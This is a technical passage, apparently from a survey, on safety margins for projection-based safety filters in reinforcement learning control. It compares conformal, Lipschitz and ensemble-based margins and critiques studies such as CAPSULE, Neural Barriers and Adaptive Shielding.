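The researchers should also examine individual failures. Whenever the robot enters a hazard, they could restore the state just before it and try many actions from there. This would show whether a safe action existed, how far the learned sensitivity was from the true one, and how much of the error came from curvature. They could then count the failures due to each cause instead of inferring the cause from total costs.

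The filter in the 2024 study already tries out actions in this way, so the method exists. For a four-legged robot with 12 action components, its search took about 0.46 seconds per decision, so examining 10,000 decisions would take about 77 minutes.

That filter also provides one result of the proposed experiment. With exact simulation and a signal that includes speed, it had zero cost on the Point tasks and no violations on the four-legged robot. The experiment still needs a test of each change alone, one using exact simulation with the original cost and the other using a learned linear model with the signal that includes speed.

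## How large a safety margin does a given error require?

A designer who expects model error can make the layer aim below the limit. With a margin m, the layer requires the predicted signal to be at most C − m instead of C, so a corrected action satisfies ĝᵀa* = d − m. The true signal then exceeds its limit by

c̄(s′) − C = e − m, where e = b + (g − ĝ)ᵀa* + r

is the prediction error at the executed action. A corrected action therefore causes a violation only if the error exceeds the margin. An action that passes unchanged has at least m of predicted headroom, so it has at least the same protection.

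The margin also changes the executed action, and with it the error. Using the earlier split g = ρĝ + g⊥, and leaving out drift and the remainder, the excess is

(ρ − 1)d + g⊥ᵀμ − ρm.

Each unit of margin lowers the true signal by ρ units, where ρ is the ratio of the true response to the estimated response. In the hall at 26 °C, ρ was 2, and without a margin the temperature exceeded the limit by 1 °C. A margin of 0.5 °C removes this excess, because the layer then allows a predicted rise of 0.5 °C, and the true rise is 1 °C instead of 2 °C.

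If ρ is negative, the correction goes in the wrong direction, and no margin can compensate for that. Adding a margin does harm because it makes the correction longer. In the earlier example with one wrong sign, ρ is −0.6, and a margin of 0.1 increases the true rise from 0.4 to 0.46.

### Random errors

If the errors at corrected actions are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, a margin of 1.645σ leaves a 5% chance of a violation at each corrected step. When σ is 0.1 °C, the margin is 0.16 °C. If the errors have a nonzero average, for example because the model leaves out drift, the designer has to add that average to the margin.

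A 5% chance of a violation per step is high for a machine that runs all day, because it averages 50 violations in 1,000 corrected steps. If the errors are independent, a 99% probability of no violations in 1,000 steps requires a per-step chance p such that (1 − p)^1000 = 0.99. This gives p ≈ 0.00001 and a margin of about 4.3σ.

| Independent corrected steps | Margin for a 99% chance of no violation |
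|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33σ |
| 100 | 3.72σ |
| 1,000 | 4.26σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.61σ |

A learned model's errors are rarely independent, because the model repeats its error whenever the machine returns to the same state and action. In the extreme case, one random error applies to a whole run. A margin of 2.33σ is then enough for 99% of runs, however long they are. With 1.645σ, 95% of runs have no violations and the other 5% violate the constraint at every corrected step. The average is still 50 violations per 1,000 corrected steps, but one continuous violation may damage servers that would survive 50 brief ones.

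Correlation also makes σ harder to measure. If errors persist for about 100 steps, a log of 1,000 steps contains only about ten independent errors.

Heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, matter much more. Sudden contact can produce heavy tails. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same σ, the margin for a 5% chance of violation per step falls slightly, to 1.36σ. But the margin for a 1% chance over 1,000 independent steps rises from 4.3σ to about 28σ. A designer who assumed normal errors and chose 4.3σ would expect violations in 1% of runs, but they would occur in about 92%.

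If the designer knows only σ, Cantelli's inequality gives a margin that works for any distribution. That margin is 4.4σ for a 5% chance per step and about 315σ for the 1,000-step target. A margin for long runs therefore depends mainly on the shape of the tail, and ordinary test data contain the least information about the tail.

### Constants and worst-case bounds

The simplest margin is a constant, such as the gaps of 0.1 and 0.05 that Dalal and colleagues left inside their walls. It has to cover the largest error anywhere the layer makes corrections. If the temperature model errs by 0.05 °C at night and by 0.5 °C under heavy load, the constant must be 0.5 °C, and the operator pays for unnecessary cooling every night. Tests can show that a constant was large enough for one policy and one set of conditions, but a new policy may visit states where the error is larger.

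A worst-case bound lets the margin vary. Liu and colleagues' bound, described earlier, suggests the margin

m = c + (L + L̂)ε,

where ε is the distance from the current state and action to the nearest data point, c is the error at that point, and L and L̂ are Lipschitz constants, which cap how fast the true signal and the prediction can change. If c is 0.05 °C, the two constants add up to 0.4 °C per unit of distance and the nearest data point is half a unit away, the margin is 0.25 °C. If the constants are right, this covers the error at every step, whatever its distribution.

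The designer can often calculate an upper bound on L for the learned model but has to guess L for the real machine. The steepest slope between any two measurements gives only a lower bound on L, because the machine may respond more steeply between them. In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can find a value of L for unknown dynamics without being overly conservative.

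Margins that grow with distance from the data are also hard to keep small when actions have many components. If each component ranges from −1 to 1, a grid that keeps every action within 0.1 of a data point in each component needs 100 points for two components and 10 billion for ten, at every state. With realistic amounts of data, most distances are large, and so are the margins. Disagreement within an ensemble is often used instead of distance. A margin can also grow with the size of the action.

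### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the margin from measured errors without assuming a distribution or a Lipschitz constant. For a projection layer, it works as follows:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and set aside n other transitions for calibration.
2. For each of these, compute the error: the observed next signal minus the predicted one.
3. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
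4. Use the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the margin.

With 99 calibration errors and δ = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The method assumes that the 99 errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and it exceeds the margin only if it is among the five largest. The chance of that is at most 5%, even if the error distribution has heavy tails.

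The guarantee holds on average across all situations in the calibration data, so the margin might cover 99% of errors at low temperatures and only 60% near the limit, where the layer makes most of its corrections.

Guaranteeing a small failure probability takes a lot of data. For δ = 0.00001, with fewer than about 100,000 calibration errors, the position in step 4 is beyond the end of the list and the only valid margin is infinite. A designer who wants protection for whole runs can instead record the largest error in each of 99 complete runs and use the largest of those as the margin. If the next run is exchangeable with the 99, the margin covers all its errors with 99% probability, even if errors within a run are correlated.

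A learning policy breaks the assumption in both versions. If the policy learns to keep the hall warmer than it was in the calibration data, the next error is no longer equally likely to take each rank. If the model is less accurate at high temperatures, most new errors could rank near the top. The margin also changes which actions are executed, so errors measured without it may differ from those that occur with it.

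Even with a fixed policy, choosing a margin is difficult because the distribution of states changes during an episode. If a robot starts in open space and ends up among obstacles, the constraint model makes different errors at the end. Selection by an optimiser can have a similar effect. In tests by Thind and colleagues, the margin covered far fewer errors at the decisions the optimiser chose than at random inputs.

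### Adaptive Shielding

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, acknowledge that the data a policy generates are not exchangeable. They use adaptive conformal prediction, which updates the margin as new errors arrive to keep the share of errors larger than the margin near δ. Gravity, friction and other physical properties change from one episode to the next, and the model infers them from recent transitions. The first 100 steps of each episode supply calibration data, so the conformal margin offers no protection during those steps.

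The shield filters sampled actions instead of projecting. It draws several from the policy, predicts the next state for each and computes

predicted clearance − 2Γ,

where Γ is the conformal margin for the error in the predicted state. The factor of 2 covers an error in the robot's position and another in the obstacle's. The shield then chooses at random among the highest-scoring actions with a positive score. If there are none, it executes the action with the highest score anyway.

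The theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where ε̄ is the share of steps at which the shield finds no action with a positive score. If δ is 2%, as in the study, and the shield finds no such action at 5% of steps, the bound is 6.9%. The proof assumes that the margin still covers the error with probability 1 − δ after the shield has chosen an action. This assumption may fail because the shield tends to choose actions with high predicted clearance, some of which score well only because the model underestimates their danger.

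The tests used two simulated robots on four tasks each. Averaged over the eight tasks, a penalty-based baseline that received the true physical properties as input was unsafe at 1.70% of steps. The full method, which had to infer the properties, was unsafe at 1.56% of steps with 50 sampled actions per decision and at 1.73% with 20. With 50 samples, it was still above 2% on two of the eight tasks. Each result averages only three training runs, and the differences between runs were often larger than the improvement.

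The full method also adds a safety term to the training objective. On the four tasks with the simpler robot, this term alone averaged 1.63%, compared with 1.58% when the shield was added with 50 samples, so the conformal margin contributed little in these tests. Kwon and colleagues found no clear benefit from using more samples, partly, they suggest, because large prediction errors can make the shield misjudge which actions are safest. They also report that their method balanced reward and safety better than six established algorithms when physical properties were outside the training range.

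### Neural Barriers

A method from October 2026 combines conformal prediction with a barrier function and does project. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, model a drone in wind as

ṡ = f(s) + G(s)a + d̂(s),

where f and G come from a fixed model and a neural network learns the disturbance d̂ during flight. The margin covers the error in d̂. Because G is fixed, it covers errors in drift but not in the constraint sensitivity. Extra weight, one of the paper's own examples of a disturbance, would also change how strongly the motors accelerate the drone.

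The method allows for changing conditions by giving older calibration errors less weight and clearing the calibration set whenever a new version of the network replaces the old one. Weighting generally reduces the loss of coverage that occurs when old errors differ from new ones, but doesn't eliminate it. Pan and colleagues nevertheless state the full coverage probability.

Nobody can measure the true disturbance directly, so the method needs a way to calculate the calibration errors. One version estimates the disturbance from the change in state over a short time step, and its guarantee is only as good as that estimate. The other version uses a theorem. If q is a conformal bound on the error in the predicted state, then the error in the disturbance is at most

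½Λ + (L̂ + 2)q,

where Λ caps how fast the gap between the learned and true disturbance can change over time, and L̂ is the Lipschitz constant of the learned disturbance. Even perfect state predictions, with q = 0, leave a margin of ½Λ. The state can be right at both ends of an interval although the disturbance was wrong in between.

In simulation, a robot had to follow a circle that lay inside a forbidden zone, under three kinds of disturbance and with one obstacle or several. One version calculated the safety margin from the estimated disturbance and the other from the theorem. Both margins were meant to cover 60% of errors, and neither version had a violation in ten trials of each setting. With one obstacle and learning during the run, the robot's average distance from the obstacle was 0.16–0.36 m using the estimated disturbance and 1.10–2.62 m using the theorem.

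These results don't show that the 60% figure is a probability of safety. In the same online tests with the estimated disturbance, the margin covered the true error only 57–67% of the time, so about 40% of the errors exceeded it without causing a violation. The filter was probably conservative in other ways, since it uses the same margin in every direction and allows for the worst combination of errors.

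The real test used a 38-gram drone flying a figure eight around two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. The test used the estimated disturbance and a target of 90%.

| Filter | Time in violation | Average distance from obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin, no learned disturbance | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Neural barrier, four versions | 0.38–1.43% | 0.12–0.18 m |
| Adaptive barriers with a simpler disturbance model | about 53% | 0.06 m |

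The neural barrier was far safer than the adaptive methods, but the plain worst-case filter was safer still and kept the drone further away. Each figure is an average over five flights. According to the paper's abstract, safety holds "at all time", but the probability in the theorem applies to a single instant.

### Tightening one constraint and relaxing another

Conformal margins do not guarantee that an acceptable action will exist at the next step. He et al. address this for a filter that needs no dynamics model at decision time. The filter learns a function q(s), which is at most zero in safe states, and a state-action barrier function Q(s, a), which is at most zero for actions that lead to safe states. Used as a projection layer, it executes the nearest action with Q(s, a) ≤ 0.

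The training data come from an expert controller that is known to be safe from some starting states. With perfect learning, the two functions satisfy

Q(s, expert's action) ≤ βq(s) and q(s′) ≤ Q(s, a), with 0 ≤ β < 1.

The left condition ensures that a safe state has at least one acceptable action, and the right condition ensures that every acceptable action leads to a safe state.

Now suppose each condition can fail by up to ε. At the edge of the safe set, where q = 0, the expert's action may have Q = ε. A layer that accepts only actions with Q ≤ 0 could then reject every action, including the safe one. The layer must therefore accept actions with Q up to some κ > 0.

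This lets q rise to κ + ε at the next step, where the expert's action may have Q as high as β(κ + ε) + ε. The layer still accepts that action if this value is at most κ, which requires

κ = (1 + β)ε / (1 − β).

The highest value q can reach is then κ + ε = 2ε/(1 − β). The designer must tighten the state constraint by that amount before training to keep the real signal within its limit. Both changes are needed, because relaxing the layer alone could let the machine cross its limit, and tightening the constraint alone could leave the machine in a state where the layer rejects every action.

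In a simulated car task, the error was ε = 0.083 with β = 0.1, so the formulas give κ ≈ 0.10 and a tightening of 0.18, which He and colleagues rounded up to 0.2. This tightening applies to every limit, so the permitted speeds shrink from 0–1 to 0.2–0.8. With the same error and β = 0.9, the tightening would be 1.66, leaving no permitted speed. The formulas divide by 1 − β because errors accumulate, as they do for an ordinary barrier function, where the worst excess is ε/α.

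This guarantee covers every step of an unlimited run, but only if the error is at most ε for all relevant states and all actions. He and colleagues checked the inequalities at their training samples and used a statistical inequality to extend the result beyond those samples with high confidence. This check can limit how much of the space has larger errors, but a policy could still spend most of its time in that part of the space. Checking at training samples also tends to make a network look more accurate than it is.

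The main safety comparison used a barrier trained by reinforcement learning, which the guarantee does not cover. There, β is 1, so the required margins are infinite, and the learning error may have no bound. A filter using this barrier nevertheless raised the share of safe runs from 58–82% to 96–100% for four controllers, over 141 starting positions. A filter based on a learned dynamics model reached only 79–89%, although the model's mean squared error was 0.00024. He and colleagues suggest that errors in the model and in its barrier added up. The model-based barrier also had a horizon of only 20 steps, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

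### Correcting the model during operation

A smaller error needs a smaller margin, so a controller can also try to estimate the error as it occurs and subtract it. A disturbance observer does this by comparing the predicted state with the measured one and attributing the difference to a disturbance. *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (Kalaria, Lin and Dolan, 2024) combines an observer with a neural network that learns the lasting part of the model error, so the observer only handles the rest, such as changing wind.

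The observer updates its estimate at fixed intervals of length T and holds it constant in between:

d̂ = −a(ŝ − s) / (e^(aT) − 1),

where ŝ − s is the prediction error at the update and a > 0 is a tuning constant. For a constant disturbance d, one interval is enough to reach e^(−aT)d, or about 90% of the true value if aT = 0.1.

The estimate of a changing disturbance lags because it describes the previous interval. If the rate of unmodelled heating in the server hall can change by 0.1 °C per step from one step to the next, the margin must cover about 0.1 °C even with perfect measurements. In the study's simulations, the wind direction rotated five times a second, so an estimate a tenth of a second old would point in the opposite direction.

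Errors in the sensitivity are especially hard for an observer to handle because it measures (g − ĝ)ᵀa for the previous action, while the layer must correct for the error in the next one. Suppose the hall's true response is twice the estimate and the last action was zero, so the observer measures no error. If the policy then proposes (−2, −2), the layer makes the same correction as before and the hall still reaches 28 °C. The discrepancy caused by this lag is small only if successive actions are similar, which a reinforcement learning policy does not ensure.

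Kalaria and colleagues cite a bound on the observer's error that requires a known limit on how fast the disturbance changes. They list this bound as an input to their algorithm, but the constraint they print includes only the disturbance estimate, with no margin for its error. They then trained a small real car for ten minutes with each method to drive between two points around a forbidden zone.

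| Method | Steps in violation per trip |
|---|---|
| No filter | 146.1 |
| Filter with learned model error | 7.33 |
| Filter with observer | 2.60 |
| Filter with both | 2.07 |

The observer accounted for most of the improvement over using the learned model error alone. The difference between 2.60 and 2.07 could be due to chance, since the study gives no spread. Even the best version violated constraints for about two steps per trip, which is plausible for a filter that moves actions exactly onto an estimated boundary.

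### Guarantees for a step, a run or an average

If random errors are unbounded, a long enough run will almost certainly contain a violation, whatever the margin. *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety* (Cosner, Sadalski et al., 2023) therefore bounds the risk over a fixed number of steps. A neural network learns the mean and covariance of the model error in each state. The filter shifts its prediction by the mean and adds a margin of ½λV, where V is the total variance of the error and λ limits the curvature of the barrier function h. This margin keeps the expected value of h at the next step at or above (1 − α)h(s).

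If h never exceeds M, the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

1 − (h(s₀)/M)(1 − α)^K,

where s₀ is the starting state. For a run that starts at the safest possible state, with α = 0.001, the bound is 63% over 1,000 steps. Reducing it to 1% requires α ≈ 0.00001, so the filter could let h shrink by only 0.001% per step on average. If the run starts at h = M/2, the bound is never below 50%. The theorem also requires the learned mean and covariance to be correct, and the error must not depend on the action.

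| Method | What the guarantee covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz margin | Every step | Correct Lipschitz constants |
| Ordinary conformal margin | One step, or one run if calibrated on runs | Exchangeable errors |
| Kwon and colleagues | Long-run average | The margin stays calibrated under the shield |
| Pan and colleagues | One instant | Recent errors resemble the next one, and the effect of the action is known |
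| He and colleagues | Every step | Error of at most ε for all relevant states and all actions |
| Kalaria and colleagues | Nothing without an added margin | A known limit on how fast the disturbance changes |
| Cosner and colleagues | A run of K steps | Correct mean and covariance, and error independent of the action |

A designer can convert a guarantee for one step into a guarantee for a whole run by adding up the failure probabilities of the steps, which is valid even if the errors are correlated. If each step has a 10% chance of failure, the total reaches 100% after ten steps, or a tenth of a second for the drone, which makes 100 decisions a second.

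A long-run average cannot be converted this way because, like a budget for expected cost, it allows all the violations to occur consecutively.

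## Can an ensemble tell the layer when its model is unreliable?

Before executing an action, a layer with an adaptive margin needs some indication of how wrong its model is likely to be. An ensemble can provide this without relying on distance to the training data. The designer trains several models on the same task and treats their disagreement as a warning, since their predictions should be similar where the data determine the answer and differ where the data are thin.

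### Training the members

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, describe a widely used recipe. Each member is a neural network with two outputs, a predicted mean μ and a predicted variance σ². If y is the observed signal, training minimises

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²),

which is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution without its constant. A large σ² makes the second term smaller, and the first term keeps σ² from growing without limit.

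The ensemble's members start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave every member the full dataset. They found that training on random resamples, which contain only about 63% of the distinct data points, made the members' predictions worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) used resamples for models of robot dynamics and found five members sufficient.

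The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of its members' normal distributions. The mixture's mean is the average of the members' means, and its variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the σₖ² + variance of the μₖ.

Averaging the noise that the ensemble members predict gives an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system. The spread of their mean predictions gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data. Only the spread is meant to show that the model is unreliable.

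### Two margins from three members

Suppose the server hall is at 26 °C, 1 °C below its limit, and the policy proposes cutting fan speed by two units. Three ensemble members estimate the sensitivity to fan speed as −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4 °C per unit, so they predict rises of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 °C. Their predicted noise has standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 °C. The average noise variance is 0.020 and the variance of the predicted rises is 0.027. The total is 0.047, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.22 °C.

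For a cut of four units, the variance of the means is four times as large, while the noise stays the same. Disagreement about a sensitivity therefore grows with the action, and so does the error it is supposed to cover, (g − ĝ)ᵀa.

The three sensitivities have a standard deviation of 0.082. A designer could add twice this standard deviation to the average sensitivity, which requires (0.3 + 2 × 0.082)|a| ≤ 1. Alternatively, the layer could accept an action only if the most pessimistic member predicts it is safe, which requires 0.4|a| ≤ 1.

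| Rule | Largest cut allowed (units) | Rise if the true sensitivity is −0.4 | Rise if it is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, no margin | 3.33 | 1.33 °C | 1.67 °C |
| Most pessimistic member | 2.50 | 1.00 °C | 1.25 °C |
| Average plus twice the spread | 2.16 | 0.86 °C | 1.08 °C |

Both margins work if the true sensitivity is −0.4 but fail if it is −0.5, which is outside the members' range. If the true sensitivity were another random draw from the distribution that produced the K members, it would lie beyond the most pessimistic member with probability 1/(K + 1). That probability is 25% for three members and 17% for five, and reducing it to 1% would take 99 members. These figures are optimistic, because members trained on the same data can all err in the same direction.

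Disagreement can also leave the layer without an acceptable action. If the hall is already above its limit, fan speed is the only control, and the members disagree about the sign of its effect, then no setting is safe according to all of them.

### CAPSULE

Ensembles had appeared alongside barrier functions before: *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) mentions a method by Luo and Ma that pairs one with barrier certificates. CAPSULE, which Narava and colleagues presented in April 2026, puts an ensemble inside a projection layer. Each member is a control-affine model that predicts the change in the state:

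Δs ~ N(f̂ₖ(s) + Ĝₖ(s)a, σₖ(s)²).

Narava and colleagues train the ensemble members on one million recorded transitions before reinforcement learning begins, then average them into one f̄, Ḡ and σ̄. The average of several control-affine models is also control-affine, so the layer solves the same kind of problem as with one model. The predicted noise depends only on the state. According to the paper, letting it depend on the action as well complicates learning and gives poor estimates when samples are limited.

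During online training, a second network called the compensator learns from past corrections and adds its output to the policy's proposal. The layer then looks for the smallest further correction u, together with a slack ε ≥ 0:

minimise ‖u‖² + kε², subject to h(s + f̄ + Ḡa − p_δσ̄) ≥ (1 − α)h(s) − ε.

Here a is the action after all corrections, and p_δ is the number of standard deviations for the chosen confidence level. The slack guarantees that the problem has a solution even when no action satisfies the barrier condition.

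Narava and colleagues write that the slack is zero whenever a valid action exists, but a quadratic penalty does not quite achieve that. Suppose the predicted barrier value has to rise by v, and each unit of correction raises it by q. The optimal slack is then

ε = v / (1 + kq²).

With q = 0.1 and k = 1,000, the layer falls 9% short of the required rise. A larger k reduces this shortfall, but it stays large wherever the action has little effect on the barrier.

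The tests used three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker and HalfCheetah. Each earns reward for running fast and incurs a cost when it exceeds a velocity limit. The baselines were TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, another constrained reinforcement learning algorithm, all with a cost budget of zero. Every method trained for one million steps with five random seeds, with ten evaluation episodes after each update.

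The paper reports results as learning curves, without a table of violation counts. CAPSULE had the fewest violations on Hopper and reduced them substantially on Walker, while keeping competitive returns. TRPO-Lagrangian earned more on both robots but broke the limit more often. On HalfCheetah, all methods had many violations because an episode continues after the robot falls over or breaks the limit, but CAPSULE still had fewer than the baselines. None of the baselines corrects individual actions, so the comparison doesn't show whether an ensemble improves on an ordinary projection layer.

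### What CAPSULE's margin covers

The margin p_δσ̄ comes from the members' average predicted noise. Averaging f̂ₖ and Ĝₖ discards their disagreement, so the margin stays the same however much they disagree. In the server hall, the average noise is 0.13 °C, and a margin of twice that allows a cut of 2.44 units. If the members' sensitivities were 0, −0.3 and −0.6 instead, the largest allowed cut would fall from 2.16 to 1.27 units under the rule based on spread, but stay at 2.44 under the rule based on noise. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) describes another barrier-function method, which uses the members' variances for noise and their disagreement to check the model.

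The noise estimate may still include some model error. For a given mean prediction, the σ² that minimises the likelihood loss is the average squared error, which includes any systematic error as well as noise. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so σ̄ mostly measures how badly the control-affine model fits. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows the same effect with an ensemble trained on a curve that was hard to fit in a region with almost no noise. In that region, the ensemble overestimated the noise while its members disagreed little.

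However, this covers only typical errors near the training data. Chua and colleagues warn that predicted variances take arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs. The margin may also be too small, because CAPSULE's printed loss gives log σ² twice the weight it has in the normal likelihood. If the code does the same and each state coordinate has its own σ, the predicted variance will be half the squared error, and the margin will be 29% too small.

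Because σ̄ does not depend on the action, the margin does not grow with the action as the sensitivity error does.

A more basic problem is that CAPSULE subtracts p_δσ̄ from every coordinate of the predicted state, which is cautious only if h increases with each coordinate. The natural barrier for a velocity limit, h = v_max − v, decreases with velocity. If the limit is 2 m/s, the predicted velocity is 1.95 m/s and p_δσ̄ is 0.1 m/s, the constraint uses 1.85 m/s. The headroom then appears to be 0.15 m/s instead of 0.05 m/s, so the margin lets the robot run faster. For a barrier that is linear in the state, the cautious version subtracts p_δ|∇h|ᵀσ̄ from the predicted barrier value, where |∇h| contains the absolute value of each derivative. The printed constraint has the wrong sign for the velocity barrier, though the implementation may handle it correctly.

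Narava and colleagues report no run without the uncertainty term, so the margin's contribution to the reduction in violations is unknown. The reduction could come from the barrier, the compensator or the pretrained model.

### When the members are wrong together

Each member's estimate is the true value plus a shared error β and an individual error ηₖ. The spread between members depends only on the ηₖ. If β is large and the ηₖ are small, the members agree closely on a wrong answer.

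A gap in the data can make an ensemble's members agree on a wrong prediction. In the earlier example of a machine with two controls, every recorded action had a₁ = a₂, the true sensitivity was (1, −1), and every estimate of the form (k, −k) fitted perfectly. If the members are linear models, gradient descent on such data changes their estimates only along (1, 1), so each member's k depends only on its random starting weights. If those weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the members' predictions for the action (0.8, −0.8) have a spread of about 0.11 but a typical error of about 1.6.

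The disagreement in this case comes from the initialisation and is 14 times too small. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would shrink every k towards zero and remove even this disagreement. Resampling the data does not help, because every resample also has a₁ = a₂.

Members can also share a structural error. Every member of CAPSULE's ensemble is linear in the action, so if the true response is curved, more data will bring all the members closer to the same best linear fit. Their disagreement then tends to zero, but the error from curvature remains.

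Researchers disagree about how much this matters for CAPSULE's robots. In *Robust Model Based Reinforcement Learning Using L1 Adaptive Control*, Sung, Karumanchi and colleagues (2024) replaced the nonlinear model in a reinforcement learning algorithm with a control-affine model of matching size, which failed to learn HalfCheetah's dynamics. Narava and colleagues cite this result and attribute such problems to learning the model while the policy is also changing. After offline pretraining, their control-affine ensemble reached a loss comparable to a nonlinear ensemble's, but a low loss doesn't establish that the control-affine ensemble's sensitivities are right.

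Sung and colleagues' method includes a check that could help a projection layer. They keep the nonlinear model, take its tangent at the current action, and compute a new tangent whenever the tangent's prediction differs from the model's by more than a set tolerance. This detects linearisation error directly, but it can't detect errors in the nonlinear model.

### How well disagreement tracks error

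*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) reports the most relevant numbers for a sensor-based model, from tests of a published ensemble for a four-legged robot. The ensemble's five members share 89% of their parameters. For predictions one step ahead, which a projection layer uses, the members' disagreement was 8.3 times smaller than the error. Only 16% of errors were within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated normal distribution. At 100 steps, the share fell to 4.6%.

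The same disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.83 at one step and 0.90 at 100 steps (1 is a perfect ranking). It could therefore help a layer identify its riskiest decisions, but a margin of two standard deviations would be far too small. The data covered ten episodes of one robot with one gait, and the ensemble may have trained on some of them.

Singh also found that the members' predicted noise was 1,827 times smaller than the error at one step. The code penalised the squared error of a random sample from the predicted distribution, which on average is (μ − y)² + σ², so training pushed the predicted noise σ towards zero. A margin based on predicted noise, like CAPSULE's, would have been almost zero with this model, though CAPSULE's likelihood loss does not have that flaw.

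When inputs differ from the training data, an ensemble's disagreement can fail even to rank its predictions by error. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five predictors that forecast image features for a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 for actions typical of the task policy and 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, for random actions.

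In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) changed the physics instead. Their ensemble of three predictors used camera images to predict how a block would move when pushed. The table shows how much each change multiplied the error in the block's predicted position, the disagreement among the predictors, and the difference between the predicted and observed image features.

| Change | Position error | Disagreement | Observed feature error |
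|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| Higher friction | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Sudden shove | 11.2 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The shove was unpredictable, but the predictors' disagreement fell to 0.74 times its normal level two steps later, when the displaced block was in view. An alarm that went off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did in the same one-step tests.

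The predictors had learned to ignore how the block moved from one image to the next, which is where a change in friction shows up. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more diverse ensemble would not help, because no member uses that information. The ensemble responded weakly to unfamiliar actions, which the predictors do receive as input. For predictions ten steps ahead, the error grew 2.6-fold but the disagreement between members grew only 1.2-fold. The members were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model, so better-trained ones might behave somewhat differently, although the original model also ignored the block's motion.

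Disagreement might signal errors more reliably in a layer that reads a few temperature sensors than in these image-based models. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared long forecasts from unfamiliar starting states. Its image-based models drifted back towards familiar internal states, so their disagreement shrank even though the forecasts were still wrong. An ensemble that used the robot's physical state became unstable instead, and its disagreement rose with the error. A projection layer also avoids the drift of long forecasts. But Singh's ensemble used physical measurements too, and its disagreement was much too small even for one-step forecasts.

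The best evidence that ensemble disagreement can improve safety is still the block-pulling experiment by Seo and colleagues, where using it made failures less common. None of these studies measured disagreement about the constraint sensitivity itself.

### Correcting the scale

If an ensemble's disagreement ranks errors well but is too small, a designer can multiply it by a constant fitted to held-out errors. For the published robot ensemble, Singh needed a factor of 6.6 at one step and 42 at 368 steps. With a separate factor for each horizon, fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, about the right share of errors fell within one standard deviation. At 100 steps, 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations instead of 95%, because the errors had heavy tails.

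The correction was less reliable for models that Singh trained and then tested on unseen episodes. Its coverage was acceptable in only 72 of 180 checks, although average coverage was close to the target. A projection layer needs only the one-step factor, which conformal calibration can set under the same conditions as for any other margin.

Training the members separately also helps. On four test trajectories, the squared one-step error of an ensemble with independent members was 2.6 times what its spread implied, compared with 7.6 times for an ensemble whose members shared most of their network. The independent ensemble had 3.5 times as many parameters.

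Vakalis combined disagreement with distance from the training data into a single score. This score slightly improved the ranking for the models used to design it. On two other types of model, the unchanged score lowered the rank correlation from 0.776 to 0.756 and from 0.417 to 0.388. A designer would therefore have to retest such a score on each new type of model.

An ensemble can be useful even without a reliable measure of uncertainty. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), five filters together achieved a 96% success rate, although one of them achieved only 78% alone. The ensemble did about as well as its best member, so it protected against one badly trained filter, but it would not protect against an error that all five shared.

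Detecting an error that all the ensemble's members share requires comparing their predictions with the real system. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, the difference between prediction and observation doubled on the slippery floor, while disagreement among the members fell. A disturbance observer uses the same information, and a layer could use it to widen its margin. But the measurement arrives only after the action, so it can't prevent the first violation.

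## How does projection work when the sensitivity itself is uncertain?

A designer who can't measure the model's error before each action can use robust projection, which assumes a limit on the error and accepts only actions that are safe for every sensitivity within that limit. Suppose the true sensitivity g is within ε of the estimate ĝ, so that ‖g − ĝ‖ ≤ ε. Ignoring drift and the remainder, the action a must satisfy gᵀa ≤ d for every such g, which is infinitely many constraints.

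Only the worst of them matters. Write g = ĝ + e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, eᵀa is at most ε‖a‖, and the error e = εa/‖a‖ reaches that value. The whole family therefore reduces to

ĝᵀa + ε‖a‖ ≤ d.

This is a second-order cone constraint. It is convex, so standard solvers can find the nearest acceptable action, but the linear layer's closed-form solution no longer applies.

The term ε‖a‖ acts as a margin. It grows in proportion to the action because the error it covers, (g − ĝ)ᵀa, does too.

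### The two-dimensional example again

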